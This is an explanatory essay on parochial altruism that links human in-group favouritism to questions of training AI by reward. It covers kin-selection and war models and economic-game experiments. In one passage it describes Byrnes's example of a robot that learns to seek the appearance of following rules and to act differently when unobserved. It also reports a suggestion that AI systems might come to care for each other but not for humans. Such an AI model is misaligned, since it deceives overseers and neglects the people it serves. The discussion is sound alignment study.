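# Parochial altruism and the narrow default scope of human moral concern

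## What parochial altruism means and why it matters for training AI

Parochial altruism is the tendency to make sacrifices for members of one's own group while caring less about people outside it, or even wishing them harm. An experiment on English football supporters shows the milder form. For *Identity and Emergency Intervention*, Levine, Prosser and colleagues (2005) recruited 45 male students at Lancaster University who supported Manchester United. Each student filled in questionnaires about his team and then walked alone across the campus, supposedly to watch a video. On the way he saw a jogger, who was working for the researchers, slip on a grass bank, clutch his ankle and shout in pain. The jogger wore a Manchester United shirt, a plain sports shirt or the shirt of United's rival, Liverpool. Among the students who noticed the fall, 12 of 13 stopped to help when he wore the United shirt,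 compared with 4 of 12 when he wore the plain shirt and 3 of 10 when he wore the Liverpool shirt.

Most of these students helped a fellow supporter and walked past anyone else. Indifference explains this better than hostility does, since they helped the Liverpool fan about as rarely as the man with no visible allegiance. The experiment could have missed a modest dislike of Liverpool fans, because each figure comes from about a dozen students and the hidden observers who scored their behaviour knew which shirt the jogger would wear. Those weaknesses are unlikely to explain the much larger gap between the United shirt and the other two.

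Levine and colleagues then staged the same accident for 32 United supporters who had first answered questions about being football fans in general. This time 8 of 10 helped the man in the United shirt and 7 of 10 helped the man in the Liverpool shirt, but still only 2 of 9 helped the man in the plain shirt. A few minutes of questions had apparently led supporters to extend their concern to a rival fan, but not to a man who showed no sign of liking football.

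### Altruism, parochialism and hostility

Altruism means benefiting someone else at some loss to oneself. A person's in-group is the people they count as belonging to the same group as themselves, and the out-group is those they count as belonging to another. Parochialism means giving more weight to the welfare of in-group members than to that of out-group members. A person can be altruistic without being parochial, like someone who gives as readily to strangers abroad as to neighbours. A miser who never gives anything away can still be parochial if he would rather see a compatriot win the lottery than a foreigner.

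Researchers use "parochial altruism" in a broad and a strict sense. The broad sense requires only costly help for the in-group combined with parochialism, so the United supporters qualify. The strict sense adds hostility to outsiders. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace it to Darwin's idea that "in-group love" and "out-group hate" evolved together. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modeled this idea formally in 2007. Psychologists often study both parts under the same name. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2015), in *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology*, include both extra cooperation within the group and a readiness to reject or harm outsiders. They also observe that "hate" in such studies usually means not helping.

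Treating hostility toward outsiders and low concern for them as the same thing hides a difference in how people behave. Someone who wants outsiders to suffer will look for chances to hurt them, while someone who merely cares little about them will hurt them only when there is something else to gain.

A formula from Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, makes these distinctions exact. It scores an outcome from the point of view of the person choosing:

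u = x + αx_i + γx_o

Here x is the chooser's own payoff, x_i the payoff of an in-group member and x_o the payoff of an out-group member. The weight α (alpha) is how much the chooser values one unit for the in-group member relative to one unit for herself, and γ (gamma) is the equivalent weight for the out-group member. She chooses the option with the higher u.

Suppose a woman has α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, and can pay 1 to give someone else 3. If the recipient belongs to her in-group, u changes by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5, so she pays. If the recipient is an outsider, u changes by −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, so she refuses. She would also move 1 unit from an outsider to an in-group member if it cost her nothing, because u would change by 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3.

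She does this without hatred. She would gladly give the outsider money if it cost her nothing, and would even pay 1 to give him 6, because −1 + 0.2 × 6 = +0.2. But she would also accept any loss to him smaller than 2.5 units for each unit an in-group member gained, since 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. A low weight can therefore lead to a good deal of harm wherever the group gains at an outsider's expense.

Holding α at 0.5 and changing γ gives the main types:

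| γ | Type | Pay 1 to give an outsider 3? | Move 1 from an outsider to an in-group member? | Destroy 1 of an outsider's units, at no cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Universalist | Yes (+0.5) | Indifferent (0) | No (−0.5) |
| 0.2 | Parochial, some concern for outsiders | No (−0.4) | Yes (+0.3) | No (−0.2) |
| 0 | Parochial, neglect of outsiders | No (−1) | Yes (+0.5) | Indifferent (0) |
| −0.2 | Parochial, hostile to outsiders | No (−1.6) | Yes (+0.7) | Yes (+0.2) |

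A person is parochial if γ, the weight they give the out-group, is lower than α, the weight they give the in-group, and hostile if γ is below zero. Böhm and colleagues accordingly call any positive γ "outgroup love", even when it is well below α. A few people have a γ above α and favour the out-group. A universalist gives both groups equal weight, but that weight can be low, and someone whose α and γ are both zero helps nobody.

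Two weights are a simplification, because people belong to many groups and feel differently about different outsiders. A more general notion is the scope of concern, or moral circle, which is the set of beings whose welfare an agent gives weight for their own sake, and how much weight each gets. The phrase "for their own sake" excludes much decent conduct. A shopkeeper who is kind to foreign customers only because they spend money is pursuing x, and his γ may be zero. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that human concern reliably extends to family members and reliably excludes bacteria. Individuals and cultures differ on the cases in between, and some people care about the feelings of flies.

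### The dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma

Researchers can't measure α and γ directly, so they infer them from choices about money. They prefer games so simple that a selfish player can see at once what to do, because a player who does something else must have another motive. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that these games are less realistic than an encounter with an injured man on a grass bank.

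In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another. The recipient can't respond, so the gift mainly reflects the dictator's preferences. To look for parochialism, researchers tell the dictator which group the recipient belongs to and compare gifts to in-group and out-group members. This works badly with selfish people, who look impartial because they keep everything whoever the recipient is. A variant avoids this problem by having the dictator divide a sum between an in-group member and an out-group member, keeping none of it.

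In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 3. Each player is then better off by 1 if they defect, whatever the other does, but both gain 2 if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. By the same calculation as before, the woman with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 would cooperate with an in-group member and defect against an outsider.

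Real players also have another reason to favour their own group. When the game repeats, even a wholly selfish player may cooperate with a partner who seems likely to return the favour, and people may expect this more from members of their own group. Cooperating only within the group may therefore reflect trust rather than concern. A one-sided gift in the dictator game is better evidence of whom people care about.

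### Reward and what a learner takes from it

The formula describes the weights someone has at a given moment, but not where they came from. One account of their origin uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. A learner (an animal or a computer program) acts and then receives a reward, a number that can be positive or negative. Over many rounds, it becomes more likely to do the things that led to high reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the learner's reward in each situation. For a chess program, it might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

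Byrnes thinks the brain has a reward function too. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into parts that learn within a lifetime, such as the cortex, and parts whose circuits are specified by genes, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second group contains the innate drives, which produce reward or punishment in certain situations, such as reward for eating when hungry and punishment for pain. He thinks some innate drives also underlie compassion, friendship and spite, though how those drives work is much less clear than how hunger works.

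Learners predict rewards before they receive them. A child who has burned her hand on a stove will keep it away from a bonfire, although no bonfire has ever hurt her. She is acting on a learned reward model, her own estimate of how rewarding or unpleasant a situation will be, even one she has never encountered. The estimate can be wrong, and it can keep guiding her behavior for a long time if she never gets close enough to find out.

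Engineers who train chatbots use a similar term, "reward model", for something else. In a common method, people judge the chatbot's answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. It then supplies the reward for training the chatbot, which is the job of the reward function. The network learns to predict adult tastes and does not copy anyone's innate drives. Byrnes (2023) makes this point in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* with the example of laughter. Whatever circuit makes a baby laugh has little in common with an adult's sense of humour.

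Generalization is how behaviour or values learned in some cases carry over to new ones. It is hard to predict because the same history of reward usually fits more than one lesson. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes describes someone who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to want to be noticed following the rules, rather than to value following them as one might hope. Both lessons fit every reward the robot has received, and they lead to different behaviour only when nobody is watching.

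Kindness has the same ambiguity. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), recounts a stock example from shard theory, an account of how reward builds human values. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. A person with many such experiences might come to care about people's happiness, or only about the happiness of friends, or perhaps just about being smiled at. All three values fit the same experiences, but they have very different consequences for a stranger.

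### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Developers train many of these systems partly by reward, and humans look like an encouraging precedent. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that parents and teachers have only crude tools for shaping a child: role models, and rewards and punishments that play on the child's innate drives. They cannot adjust the brain directly, as engineers can adjust a neural network. Yet "most people are reasonably pro-social", Pope and Belrose wrote in a passage that Byrnes quotes. They also stressed that the innate drives are fairly simple. If simple reward circuitry reliably produces adults who care about others, training an AI system to care might not be so hard.

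Byrnes objected that the drives themselves are mostly responsible, and that their simplicity helps little while nobody can write them down. Another reply is that people do grow up to care about others, but they care most about family, friends and fellow members of a group. Their concern often falls well short of including everyone their choices affect. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the researcher Sam Marks suggested that AI systems that learned to care as people do might end up caring about one another but not about humans.

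Whether that worry is sound depends on what causes the narrowness. Learning from reward may produce it by default when most of the rewards for kindness come from a small circle of familiar people. Or it may come from the drives humans evolved and the rivalries they grow up among, in which case a learner with a different reward function and social environment could turn out much less parochial.

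## How natural selection could favour help for kin and group

An animal that gives up food or safety for another will tend to leave fewer offspring than one that keeps them, so genes for altruism ought to become rarer with each generation. Biologists have found several ways altruism could spread anyway, and two of them would also make concern narrow. Help can spread if it goes mainly to relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. It might also spread if groups with many helpers defeat other groups in war. The evidence on relatives is good. The explanation based on war has much weaker evidence, though it has shaped most research on parochial altruism.

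### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when help for relatives pays in papers of 1963 and 1964. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the recipient gains. Their relatedness, r, is the probability that they share the same gene by descent. It is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.125 for first cousins and about 0 for strangers.

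Suppose that a helper has 1 fewer offspring and the recipient has 3 more. A gene for helping siblings spreads, because their relatedness of 0.5 multiplied by 3 is 1.5, which is more than the 1 lost. A gene for helping cousins does not spread, because their relatedness is 0.125 and 0.125 × 3 is only 0.375. The cousin would have to gain more than 8 offspring. No benefit to a stranger is large enough, because a stranger's relatedness is 0.

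The rule has the same form as the formula for u in the previous section, with r in place of the weight α. Animals that followed it exactly would behave as if they valued a sibling's offspring half as much as their own. But the rule is about which genes spread, and animals can't see genes, so they need cues to tell who is kin. Levy and Lo (2022), in *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making*, mention facial resemblance, smell and physical proximity. An animal that cares for whoever it grew up with will usually be caring for kin, but it will also care for any unrelated animal that grew up with it. Selection for helping kin can therefore produce some concern for non-kin.

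A family that expects everyone to do their share can also sustain more help than relatedness alone would justify. *Extraordinary siblings* illustrates this with three brothers named after Dostoevsky's Karamazovs. Dmitri is often in trouble and can never repay anyone. If Ivan and Alyosha act separately, a gene for helping him spreads only when the benefit to him (b) is more than twice the cost to the helper (c). If Ivan instead promises to match whatever Alyosha does, and they are equally able to help, Alyosha's decision to help brings Dmitri 2b and costs each helper c. Alyosha's relatedness to each brother is 0.5, so Dmitri's benefit and Ivan's cost are both weighted by 0.5. Selection then favours helping when 0.5 × 2b > c + 0.5c, which means b need only exceed 1.5c.

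### What people will bear for relatives

People do more for close relatives than for distant ones, but it is harder to say why, since close relatives also see more of each other and return each other's favours. In *Kinship and altruism*, Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007) tested this by making help physically painful. They asked students to sit against a wall as though on a chair for as long as they could. The position hurts, and it hurts much more after about 100 seconds. The longer a student held it, the more money the researchers paid to one person. On different days that person was the student, a parent or sibling, a more distant relative such as an aunt or grandparent (r = 0.25), or a cousin. None of the relatives lived with the student, and the researchers sent them the money directly.

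The first experiment involved 24 Oxford students and paid 40 pence for every 20 seconds. Students held on longer for a parent or sibling than for an aunt or grandparent, but times for aunts and grandparents did not differ reliably from times for cousins. The men held on longer for cousins than for aunts and grandparents. A second experiment, with 40 students in London and a higher rate of pay, added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients. Times again fell as relatedness fell, but this time students held on about as long for a parent or sibling as for themselves.

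Madsen and colleagues also ran the test with Zulu participants in South Africa, using a tripwire and a stopwatch instead of the electronic timer because the sites had no electricity. They concluded that people in both cultures endured more pain for closer kin, though not in strict proportion to r. The small samples make the finer comparisons doubtful, but the broad pattern is hard to explain as politeness because everyone had to endure pain to be generous.

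Levy and Lo point out that this design could not test Hamilton's rule itself, because a student who held on longer raised both the cost and the benefit. They therefore fixed the benefit, asking 256 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem for the most they would pay so that someone else would receive $50 (or 100 shekels in Jerusalem). The money was real, and under the rules people did best by stating their true limit. If money stands in for offspring, the limit should be r times the gift, which is $25 for a sibling, $12.50 for a half-sibling, $6.25 for a cousin and nothing for a randomly chosen student.

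The average answers came close to these predictions. The one clear exception was identical twins (r = 1), for whom people offered well below the full $50. The number of years the two people had lived together made no detectable difference once the analysis included relatedness.

However, relatedness accounted for 94% of the variation among the average answers but only 31% of the variation among individual answers. People also paid more for their favourite sibling than for their least favourite, although r is the same for both. Levy and Lo acknowledge that some participants may have heard of Hamilton's rule. They also did not ask about friends, who would have been a useful comparison because r is about 0 for a friend, yet most people would give up something for one.

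### Social distance

The psychologists Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured generosity by closeness rather than by kinship. They asked people how much money they would forgo so that another person would receive $75, and found that the amount fell with social distance along a particular curve:

V = A / (1 + kN)

V is the amount someone will forgo for another person, and A is that amount before any discount for social distance. N is the other person's rank in closeness, from 1 for someone like a spouse or child to 100 for a stranger. The constant k differs from person to person, and the larger it is, the faster generosity falls as N rises.

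If A = $75 and, for illustration, k = 0.05, the person would forgo about $71 for whoever is closest to her, $50 for number 10, $37.50 for number 20 and $12.50 for number 100. In the earlier formula, she gives the stranger a weight of 12.5 ÷ 75, or about 0.17.

This curve is a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* notes that it fitted the original data better than an exponential curve, which falls by the same proportion at every step. The difference matters most for strangers. An exponential curve that also started at $75 and reached $37.50 at number 20 would fall to about $2.30 at number 100. On the hyperbola, most of the decline in concern occurs among people one knows, and the concern left for strangers is small but not negligible. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making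 patterns* describes the same pattern as reliable across settings and cultures. It also reports that six groups of unusually altruistic people placed more value than others do on the welfare of people distant from them.

The people someone feels closest to are often family. To separate the effects of kinship and closeness, Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Altruism Among Relatives and Non-Relatives*, compared relatives and non-relatives at the same social distance. People still gave up significantly more for relatives. Kinship therefore seems to increase generosity beyond the effect of closeness, as one would expect from Hamilton's rule.

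The curve describes gifts of money and may not hold for other kinds of help, since someone who gives strangers little money can still be very reluctant to see them hurt. *Social discounting of pain* reviews experiments in which people accepted pain themselves to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again. They also paid more to relieve that person's pain than to relieve similar pain of their own.

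The formula does not include group membership. A football shirt might lower N by making a stranger seem closer, but the formula does not explain why a shirt would have that effect. Kinship also does not explain why people risk their lives for large groups made up mostly of non-relatives. One possible explanation is that they expect help in return from members of their group. Another is that war between groups favoured people who were willing to take such risks.

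### A model of altruism and war

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated a population of foragers like those who lived before about 7,000 years ago. Each simulated person inherits two traits. The first determines whether she is an altruist, who pays to benefit her group, and the second whether she is parochial or tolerant. "Parochial" here means hostile to outsiders. Somebody who cared less about outsiders but traded with them happily would count as tolerant. The two traits give four types:

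| Type | Pays for the public good? | Gains from trade with outsiders? | Fights in wars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Parochial non-altruists help to start quarrels with other groups and leave the fighting to others.

The public good stands for things like shared information or insurance against a bad hunt. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 adults in her group share equally. Her own share is less than 0.001, so she loses about 0.009 by contributing, whatever the others do. If everybody contributed, each would gain 0.01 overall.

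Hostility also lowers a person's payoff. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group, for a total of up to 0.026. Parochial people gain nothing from these meetings. Since people with higher payoffs have more children, tolerant non-altruists should take over any population without wars.

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), a companion document by the same two authors, sets out what happens in each generation:

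1. Two groups meet. If their tolerant shares are f_i and f_j, the meeting is hostile with probability h = 1 − f_i f_j.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with probability |Δ|, where Δ is the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore rarely fight.
3. The group with the larger share of parochial altruists wins with probability ½ + ½|Δ|. Otherwise the war is a draw.
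4. In any war, each parochial altruist on either side dies with probability 0.14. If one side loses, each of its survivors then dies with probability 2.5|Δ|.
5. Children of randomly chosen members of the winning group take the places of the dead.
6. People play the public goods game and have children in proportion to their payoffs. A child takes each trait at random from one parent or the other, with occasional mutations.
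7. A quarter of each group leaves, and a random draw from all these migrants fills the empty places.

Suppose 50% of group A's members are tolerant and 40% are parochial altruists, while in group B 80% are tolerant and 10% are parochial altruists. Then h = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and |Δ| = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If there is a war, A wins with probability 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, and B cannot win.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
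|---|---|---|
| Peace and trade | 0.5 × 0.8 | 40% |
| Hostility without war | 0.6 × 0.7 | 42% |
| War, A wins | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65 | 11.7% |
| War, draw | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.35 | 6.3% |

If the groups trade, each tolerant member of A gains about 0.021 and each tolerant member of B gains 0.013. Both gains are larger than what a member gives up by contributing to the public good. If A wins a war, it loses between one and two of its roughly ten fighters on average. B loses perhaps one fighter and then three-quarters of everyone left, because the difference between the groups is 0.3 and 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. About 20 of B's 26 adults die, and children from A replace them. If the difference had been 0.4, nobody in B would have survived.

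Choi and Bowles began with a population of only tolerant non-altruists and ran the simulation for 50,000 generations. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the first, which we might call "selfish traders", about 15% of people were altruists and about 15% were parochial. Only 4% were both, and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the second, "generous warriors", about 85% of people were altruists and about 85% were parochial. Two-thirds were both, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could stay in either state for a very long time and then move to the other in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

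In the warlike state, war killed 3.6% of the population in each generation. This was less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles took from archaeological and ethnographic evidence, so the result did not depend on an implausible number of deaths. Wars were most common when between 40% and 70% of people were parochial altruists. When nearly everyone was a parochial altruist, groups fought less often because they were more evenly matched.

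A parochial altruist would have had more children on average if she had been some other type. Her type survived because the groups that won wars contained many people like her, so the benefits of her fighting went disproportionately to others with the same genes. This is close to Hamilton's reasoning, because war can be another way for helpers to benefit people who carry the gene for helping. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the most general form of his rule covers cases where relatedness (r) is above 0 for reasons other than family ties.

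In Choi and Bowles's model, altruism and hostility could have spread together when neither could have spread alone. This does not mean that altruism needs hostility. To isolate the effect of war, Choi and Bowles left out another way altruism might spread, in which generous groups prosper and send out more emigrants. They also left out the benefits of helping close kin.

### How forager groups treated one another

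Rusch and colleagues accept that the argument is logically consistent, but only under certain assumptions about how often and how brutally ancestral groups fought, and in what kind of conflict. They describe the evidence for these assumptions as mixed.

The best-known challenge comes from Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*. They collected every killing in the earliest good descriptions of 21 mobile forager societies, taken from a standard anthropological sample, and found 148 lethal events. Where the record clearly identified killers and victims, 55% of events involved one killer and one victim. Many arose from personal matters, such as two men competing for a woman, revenge on a particular killer, or the theft of honey. Very few were about resources. Ten of the 21 societies had no killings by two or more people acting together, and three of those had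 no killings at all.

About a third of the events grew out of disputes between groups, but 38 of those 50 came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. In the other 20 societies, the share was about 15%. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of these killings were homicides, some were feuds and a minority were acts of war.

In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg "Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands"*, Bowles (2013) replied that Fry and Soderberg had measured the wrong thing. His argument requires only that some groups sometimes fought and that groups with more altruists tended to win. The relevant measure is the share of all deaths caused by conflict between groups, which he had put at 14% on average, even if personal quarrels killed more people than wars did. Motives don't matter, because when several people from one group kill a member of another, the effect on the next generation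 is the same whether they did it to avenge a brother or to gain territory.

He also argued that the sample understates ancient warfare. It leaves out foragers who settled at rich fishing sites, some of whom fought a great deal. The societies it includes lived under the formal authority of states, which try to suppress private wars, and in a stable climate. During the Pleistocene, sharp swings in climate would often have driven groups onto each other's land.

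The Tiwi illustrate how far apart the two sides are. In one data set they are an extreme case, accounting for nearly half of all the killings. In the other, only two of the eight living or recent societies had a lower death rate from conflict between groups than the Tiwi. Bowles is right that counts of killings cannot settle how much conflict mattered for evolution, but death rates cannot settle it either. Even a good estimate of how many people died does not show who took their land, and the model also requires that groups with more altruists win and that the winners' children replace the losers.

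There is also evidence that forager groups often had reasons to get along. Fry and Söderberg point out that people move between bands and have relatives in several of them. Bands commonly ask one another for permission to use land, and people who quarrel can move apart. Choi and Bowles themselves write that groups on good terms could use land that would otherwise lie empty between hostile neighbours. They could also insure each other against bad years and exchange goods, often over long distances. Bowles thinks recent foragers had time to establish such practices because their climate was stable, and that Pleistocene groups driven together by bad weather would often have lacked them.

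Trade and permission to hunt don't prove that anyone cared about outsiders, since a band might have acted only for its own gain. Family ties across bands are different because, by Hamilton's rule, a cousin in the next band should matter more than an unrelated person in one's own. Where relatives are scattered across many groups, selection for helping kin works against limiting help strictly to one's own group.

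### From genes to culture

Even if ancient wars were common, wars between groups could favour genes for altruism only if the groups differed genetically, and migration makes groups more alike. If migrants replace a quarter of each group every generation, only about a quarter of any initial genetic difference remains after five generations, unless chance or selection renews it. Choi and Bowles found that parochial altruists became rarer in their model when they raised the migration rate or group size. They also acknowledged that there was no evidence that the two hypothetical genes exist. They had shown only that such genes, if they exist, could have evolved together with war.

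Critics have since attacked the assumptions that tied the model to human prehistory, to the point that most scholars now consider the biological interpretation implausible, according to Böhm and colleagues. War is also not needed to explain why humans cooperate so much. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two rival explanations: shared care of the young and the need to find food together.

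A cultural interpretation remains plausible, in which the traits are preferences that people acquire rather than genes they inherit. A group whose customs encourage courage and loyalty may conquer its neighbours, and the survivors may then adopt the victors' customs. Silva and Mace describe models of this kind in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, in which a group can disappear through assimilation even if many of its members live on. Migration is less of a problem here, because newcomers can learn local habits even though their genes stay the same. Cultural change can also be far quicker than genetic change, since preferences might shift within a few generations or even one lifetime.

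If the cultural interpretation is right, exposure to conflict should make people more altruistic towards their own group and more parochial, which researchers can test on living people. Böhm and colleagues consider it fairly well established that people who have lived through conflict behave more generously towards their own side. They think it is much less clear whether conflict changes underlying preferences, so they ran their own experiments.

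One field study found the opposite even for behaviour. Silva and Mace measured charitable giving in Northern Ireland before, during and after an outbreak of sectarian violence. Rusch and colleagues report that during the violence people gave less to neutral institutions and to those of the other community, but also less to those of their own.

If people acquire parochialism in this way, upbringing and experience should be able to weaken it as well as strengthen it. Choi and Bowles wrote in 2007 that teaching and even accidental exposure can redirect or override human parochialism.

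## How group membership changes cooperation and aggression

In 1971 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and three colleagues found that schoolboys in Bristol favoured their own group within minutes of being assigned to it, without any history of hostility between the groups. The researchers showed the boys some paintings and told each one that he had preferred either Klee or Kandinsky, but assigned the groups at random. The boys did not know who else was in their group and had no dealings with it. Psychologists call a group formed on such an arbitrary basis a minimal group.

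Each boy then divided points between two others, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. The points were worth money, but he could not give himself any. Most boys gave more to the member of their own group.

Some choices also forced a trade-off between the group's gain and its lead over the other group. One row of options ran from 7 points for the insider and 1 for the outsider, through 13 each, to 19 for the insider and 25 for the outsider. The last option is best for both recipients. Choosing 7 and 1 instead would give the insider 12 fewer points and the outsider 24 fewer. Under the earlier formula, a chooser would prefer this only if γ is below −α/2, which means wanting outsiders to lose. The boys tended to choose between the two extremes, with the insider slightly ahead. A wish for fairness would also have drawn them towards the middle, but it does not explain why they kept the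 insider ahead.

Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, note that other researchers have replicated the basic bias many times. They add that many psychologists came to see kindness to the in-group and spite towards the out-group as two aspects of the same tendency. Later experiments give good reason to doubt that.

### How large the bias is

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of experiments in which people could give something up to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders (d = 0.32). Here d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision toward an insider is more generous than one toward an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with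 50% if there were no bias.

Most such experiments took place in a few rich countries. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, ran the same prisoner's dilemma online with 18,411 people. Each player received 10 units, worth 25 minutes of the average wage in their country, and decided how many to give to a partner. The partner received double the amount given and faced the same decision. Each player played 12 times, each time with a new partner, and never learned what the partners had done. Some partners came from the player's own country, some came from another country, and the rest had no stated nationality.

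On average, people gave away about 41% of their units, and they gave more to compatriots than to everyone else. The gap was d = 0.22 overall and statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries. It ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but some of that spread must be chance, because most countries had only about 400 participants. Romano and colleagues tested whether the gap was smaller in countries with stronger rule of law, more religious populations or less infectious disease, among other things. None of these made a detectable difference, although overall generosity did vary with several features of a country's culture and history.

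Most participants played for hypothetical stakes, but in Brazil, India and Poland the researchers paid randomly selected participants according to their choices, and the gap between compatriots and others stayed the same.

This average bias is small, and many people do not share it. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalysed the same data and found that 48% of participants gave more to compatriots, 20% treated everyone alike and 32% gave more to foreigners and strangers. Random variation will account for some of that last group, because people rarely make 12 decisions with perfect consistency.

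The bias also depends on the kind of group. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* again found favouritism in every country, though its size varied substantially. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, an experiment connected with a mentoring programme, found no favouritism on average between people attached to different centres. In a prisoner's dilemma, 68% made the same choice for partners from either centre, and the rest split evenly between favouring their own centre and favouring the other.

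Group membership affects punishment as well as generosity. For *Parochial altruism in humans*, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) ran an experiment with two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. One player divided a sum of money with a second, as in the dictator game. A third player, who had no stake in the division, could then spend some of their own money to reduce the first player's income. The researchers varied which of the three players belonged to the same group.

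The third players enforced a norm of sharing, but they protected victims from their own group much more than victims from the other group, whichever group the offender came from. First players expected leniency from a punisher of their own group and behaved more selfishly when they had one.

### Caring more or expecting more

Cooperation within a group may reflect concern for insiders or just trust in them. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) reviews research with economic games and finds it unclear how much each explanation contributes.

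Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues developed the second explanation into a theory called bounded generalized reciprocity. The reciprocity is "generalized" because a person who helps may later receive help from someone else in the group, and "bounded" because this exchange happens only within the group. Members help one another to earn a good reputation, since people with a bad one lose the group's help.

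Reputation should not matter in a laboratory game, where players are anonymous and the group dissolves an hour later. Yamagishi argues that it still affects how people play because they follow a default strategy, which they apply to anything resembling a group unless something clearly shows that it won't work. This strategy can be sensible even if it often wastes money. Suppose that helping costs 1 unit of money and a ruined reputation costs 20. Helping is then the better choice whenever the chance that one's reputation is at stake is above 1 in 20.

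The theory and the first explanation make different predictions when a player knows that her partner belongs to her group, but the partner doesn't know which group she belongs to. If she cares more about insiders, she should still favour him. If she is relying on insiders to look after one another, she should not, because he can't know that she is one.

This change eliminated the bias in an earlier experiment by Jin and Yamagishi. Yamagishi and Mifune then repeated the test with 133 first-year students at Hokkaido University, in single-sex sessions. They divided the students into Klee and Kandinsky groups and gave each student 100 yen per game. Any amount a student passed on was doubled. In some games, both players knew each other's group. In others, only the participant knew. In the rest, the participant did not know the partner's group, which provided a baseline.

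When both players knew each other's group, men gave insiders about 14 yen more than the baseline and outsiders about 2 yen more. Women gave insiders about 10 yen more and outsiders almost exactly the baseline. When the partner didn't know the participant's group, neither sex expected insiders to be more generous than outsiders. Women then no longer favoured insiders, but men still gave insiders more.

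Yamagishi and Mifune suggest that men have an additional tendency to side with their group, that it evolved through competition between coalitions of men, and that all-male sessions brought it out. A sample of 68 men is limited evidence for these claims. The women's result fits the expectation theory very well, but the men's result shows that expecting a return is not always the whole explanation.

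Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, ran the hidden-membership test with a dictator game, in which the recipient can't give anything back, and again found support for the default strategy. Even a one-sided gift to an insider may therefore partly reflect a habit of protecting one's reputation, which makes it weaker evidence of concern than it appears.

The wider evidence suggests that concern for group members explains only part of the bias toward them. Balliet and colleagues found a bias of d = 0.42 in games where the players' payoffs depended on each other's choices, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.19 in games where they did not, such as the dictator game. The bias was also larger when both sides knew each other's group. The smaller figure is an imperfect measure of concern, because people's habit of protecting their reputation may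 inflate it, while selfish dictators, who give little to either group, lower it.

Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, argues that many in-group biases follow from simply belonging to a group, even an arbitrary one. De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022), in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, think that expected cooperation explains these biases better. They cite an experiment in which Misch, Paulus and Dunham led members of minimal groups to expect to work with people from the other group soon. This expectation reduced their preference for their own group.

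The 42-nation study offers some support for each side. Participants expected more generosity from compatriots, and these expectations were associated with favouring them. Romano and colleagues also told participants that some of their choices would appear online under a pseudonym and that others would stay private. People gave more when their choices would be public, but they favoured compatriots just as much in private. If they had been consciously building a reputation at home, privacy should have weakened the bias. A habit that people follow without thinking about who is watching could produce the same bias in both conditions.

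### Does helping insiders mean wanting to hurt outsiders?

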